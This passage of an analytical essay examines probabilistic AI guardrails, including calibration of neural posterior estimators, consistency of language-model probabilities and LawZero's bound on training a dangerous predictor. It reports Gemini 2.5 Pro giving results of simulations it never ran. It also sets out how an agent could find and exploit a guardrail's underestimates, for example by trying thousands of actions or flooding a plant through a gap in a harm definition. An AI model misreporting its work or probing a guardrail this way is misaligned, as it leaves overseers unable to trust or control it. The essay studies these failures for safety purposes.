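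*Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) trained a network to infer 16 parameters of pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. On 4,999 simulated systems, the network's posteriors were well calibrated. These systems were simulated from the assumed model, so the test does not show how the network performs if real stars differ from that model.

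*Joint Neural Posterior Estimation and Model Selection for Chemical Reaction Networks* (2026) is closer to the problem of weighing theories, because its network assigns probabilities to three possible reaction mechanisms. The paper reports high accuracy and checks calibration by sorting the probabilities into ten equal ranges and comparing the average probability in each range with how often the mechanism was correct. The lowest range, 0 to 0.1, groups a theory with a weight of 0.05 with one with a weight of 0.00005, and a plausible-set bound may depend entirely on that difference.

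*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) reviews evidence that common methods can produce overconfident posteriors, and describes remedies that penalise overconfidence during training. Overconfidence is especially dangerous for the plausible set because it takes weight away from less likely theories. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) examines posteriors with several separate regions, for which the usual single-peaked approximations are inadequate. If the data fit both a sound pipe and a cracked one, such an approximation may represent only one.

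### Asking a language model

A guardrail for a general-purpose AI system would have to assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared language models with an exact Bayesian calculation. The models had to identify which of eight classes an invented protein belonged to, given a prior, a full description of each class and the results of up to six experiments.

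Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than an agent using exact inference. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact posterior when it had a simple formula. In a harder version without a formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the reference posterior.

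Filbry and colleagues chose a form of the KL divergence that heavily penalises discarding a theory too early. But a low average divergence does not guarantee that every small weight is accurate. Eight fully described classes are also much easier to handle than an open-ended list.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models contradict themselves. In one example, sources of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. One question asks directly for the probability of closure, which is 0.307. Others ask how likely it is that one source, a newspaper, is careful (0.258), and how likely closure is if the newspaper is careful (0.114) or careless (0.374). Consistent answers must satisfy

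$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent of the seven models. Their direct answers differed from their own decompositions by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging over repeated answers would not remove them.

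Each model's highly inconsistent answers had about two to five times the error of its consistent ones, so large inconsistencies were a useful warning sign. But consistency did not ensure accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's average inconsistency was 0.08 in log-odds, while its average error was 0.34, though some of that error reflects how the model turned words such as "usually" into numbers. An error of 0.34 can cause a harm probability of 13% to be estimated as 9.6%, just below a guardrail threshold of 10%. The test used only questions whose correct answers lay between 10% and 90%, so it provides little evidence about rare harms.

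### How a small error removes the true theory

After four dry restarts, the cracked-pipe theory has a posterior weight of 0.055. With $\delta = 0.05$ and three equally weighted theories, the cut-off $\alpha$ is just below 0.0167, so the theory is in the plausible set. Suppose a network instead assigns it a weight of 0.014 and divides the rest between the other two theories in the right proportions.

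| | Exact weights | Network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the cracked-pipe theory | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| Posterior average | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Plausible-set bound | 60% | 2% |

The error of 0.041 halves the posterior average but cuts the plausible-set bound by a factor of thirty. If the pipe is cracked, a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow a restart with a 60% chance of a burst. The stated 5% failure probability does not cover this case, because it accounts only for data unlucky enough to exclude the cracked-pipe theory, and these data did not exclude it.

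If the network is known never to give a theory less than $1/k$ of its exact weight, dividing $\alpha$ by $k$ restores the guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's exact weight stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, so its estimated weight stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)/k$. With $k = 4$, the cut-off falls to 0.0042, the cracked-pipe theory returns to the set, and the bound is 60% again.

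The margin requires as much extra evidence as reducing $\delta$ by a factor of $k$. If the pipe is sound and the estimates happen to be exact, excluding the cracked-pipe theory takes about four more restarts on average.

A limit on the absolute error is much less useful. Suppose the error in every weight is at most 0.001, which would be excellent for most purposes. If the true theory's weight can fall to 0.0005, the network could still give it a weight of zero. Only a cut-off of zero would then be sure to keep the true theory, and it would keep every other theory too.

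The harm forecasts also need a margin. In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues note that if an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior probability, an estimate below $C - \varepsilon$ ensures that the posterior probability is below $C$. With $C = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the guardrail should accept only actions with estimates below 0.07. With $C = 0.002$, which an operator might need for a series of 25 actions, the same error would make the threshold negative, so the guardrail could not accept any action.

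The limit $\varepsilon$ may fail with some small probability $\beta$. If $\beta$ applies separately to each query, the failure probabilities can add up. With $\beta = 0.001$, 25 actions can add as much as 2.5 percentage points to the overall failure probability, and 1,000 actions can make the guarantee vacuous. The paper assumes that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all queries that come up in use, and leaves measuring the remaining error to future work. Measuring it is difficult because exact posteriors are available only for problems small enough not to need an approximation.

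### An agent that looks for mistakes

The exact plausible-set bound covers all actions at once, so as long as it holds, an agent gains nothing by searching for an action whose risk the guardrail underestimates. An approximate bound loses this protection, because a low average error still leaves mistakes for the agent to find.

Suppose a guardrail wrongly accepts one dangerous action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that can try 1,000 dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, and an agent that can try 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. Limiting the agent to ten attempts would keep the probability near 1%, unless the agent can practise on its own copy of the guardrail.

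An agent can learn to exploit the risk estimator's errors without wanting to cause harm, because training it to earn rewards tends to teach it whichever actions are both rewarded and accepted. In the exploding bandit, the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous, so the agent would gain most from errors that underestimate serious risks. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

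### Whether more computation is enough

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2024 paper, introduced Bengio's post about it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He expected readers to object that the paper assumes a "Bayesian oracle", a system that can supply the posterior and the harm probabilities, and that obtaining one is the hard part. He agreed and thought Bengio probably would too.

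Bengio's post gives a reason for optimism in that estimators can converge on the true posterior as computing power increases, without more data. More computation could therefore make the safety bounds more reliable, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios more powerful AI makes matters worse.

This is true in principle, but convergence can be slow. Estimating a weight of 0.0005 to within about 10% takes roughly 200,000 independent samples, and reducing the error to 1% takes 20 million. The operator also can't tell from convergence alone when the approximation is good enough, a weakness shared by the bound for i.i.d. data. An agent can also use the same computing power to search for the guardrail's mistakes.

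The evidence from language models is mixed. In Filbry and colleagues' experiment, computation through working code solved a problem that reasoning alone could not. But Potash found that a model's answers were no more consistent when it reasoned for longer about the same question.

### The probability of training a dangerous predictor

The 2026 paper comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead. It treats training as a random process that could produce many different predictors and analyzes how likely training is to produce a dangerous one.

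A *predictor* $Q$ assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, given a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The training loss is zero only if $Q$ agrees with $P_n$ on every query. People choose a harmful event $H$, and the *release threshold* is the predicted rise in its log-odds at which the guardrail withholds an answer. (The paper calls this threshold $\alpha$, but it is unrelated to the cut-off for the plausible set.)

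A predictor is *dangerous* if using it with this guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering:

$$\operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{use } Q \text{ with guardrail}) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{never answer}) > A_{\text{safe}}$$

where logit denotes the log-odds. Bengio and colleagues divide all predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, and define two quantities:

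- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. For the proof, let $\nu_t(B)$ be the probability that the predictor is in band $B$ after $t$ steps, and $d_t(B)$ the fraction of predictors in that band that are dangerous. Then

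$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(B)\,d_t(B) \;\le\; \sum_B \nu_t(B)\,C_{\text{bad}}\,d_0(B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The first inequality uses the definition of $C_{\text{bad}}$. The second holds because no $d_0(B)$ exceeds $R_{\text{shell}}$ and the band probabilities sum to one. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 50, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in 20,000.

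The strength of the result depends on whether the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each user. If each mistake had a probability of 1% and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

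They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and real mistakes may be far from independent. If one predictor in 1,000 generally underestimates the harm of gradual influence, that misconception could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be about 0.001.

An appendix to the paper makes the argument more general by treating a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ matter for the harm. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least a share $v > m/d$ of its total squared error falls in those $m$ dimensions, the probability of this is at most

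$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{2}\,\mathrm{kl}\!\left(v \,\Big\|\, \frac{m}{d}\right)\right)$$

where kl is the binary KL divergence from the PAC-Bayes bounds. Suppose 1% of the dimensions matter and danger requires 2% of the error. With 1,000 dimensions the limit is 14%, but with a million it is about $10^{-850}$. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the fraction can be much larger if errors about harm barely affect the training loss. They therefore require training to give substantial weight to safety questions.

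They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training rewards a predictor only for agreeing with the posterior on a fixed dataset, never for the consequences of its answers. Training therefore does not directly favour predictors that cause $H$. Dangerous predictors could still become more common if they happened to share features that training favours. In the worst case, all the predictors in a band are dangerous after training. If one in a million was dangerous before, $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a million and the bound is vacuous.

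Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them would reveal little about the bands where well-trained predictors are. Researchers could disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

### How this differs from a bound on true harm

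The theorem's probability is over repeated training runs on one dataset, whereas $\delta$ in the plausible-set bound is over the datasets that the true theory could generate. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior $P_n$, which may be wrong about the world. In the earlier example, the pipe had a 1% posterior probability of being brittle in frost. A predictor that reports the posterior average probability of a burst, 1.6%, matches its target exactly even if the true probability is 60%, the value that the plausible-set bound gave.

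Even a perfect copy of the posterior is safe by the paper's definition only if we also assume that the guardrail keeps the total increase in risk below $A_{\text{safe}}$ when the posterior itself makes the predictions. Small increases can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and these increases accumulated, a harm probability of one in a million would rise to about 2%.

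If the assumption holds, then with enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This simpler result does not need $C_{\text{bad}}$. The theorem adds protection against dangerous predictors that might appear earlier in training.

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero announces the paper and says that under the stated conditions the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small. It adds that the argument is "not an absolute guarantee" and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. A bound on the true probability of harm would have to cover honest mistakes, because an action can cause harm that the predictor lacked the data to foresee.

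### Defining harm in ordinary language

All these guarantees need a definition of harm, which people would probably write in ordinary language for a general-purpose system. The 2024 paper notes that labelling enough examples by hand is impractical and suggests assigning a probability to each interpretation of the definition.

Suppose the operator tells the system "do not damage the plant". The system assigns 80% probability to the reading that only a burst pipe counts as damage and 20% to the reading that any leak does. An ordinary restart of an undamaged pipe has a 10% chance of causing a leak and no chance of causing a burst. The probability of harm is therefore 0% under the first reading and 10% under the second, with a weighted average of 2%. If the threshold is 5%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the restart, and one that uses the highest probability rejects it.

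Asking the operator might show which reading they meant, but watching more restarts will not. That reading must also be among those the system considers. The 2026 paper requires the predictor never to confidently exclude the intended meaning unless the data logically rule it out, and supports this requirement with informal arguments about how language models learn meaning.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They reduce that pressure by using the definition only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, so training does not push the predictor to find gaps in it. An agent whose actions must pass the guardrail still has a reason to look for those gaps. If both readings of "damage" concern only the pipe, the agent could flood the plant by opening a valve.
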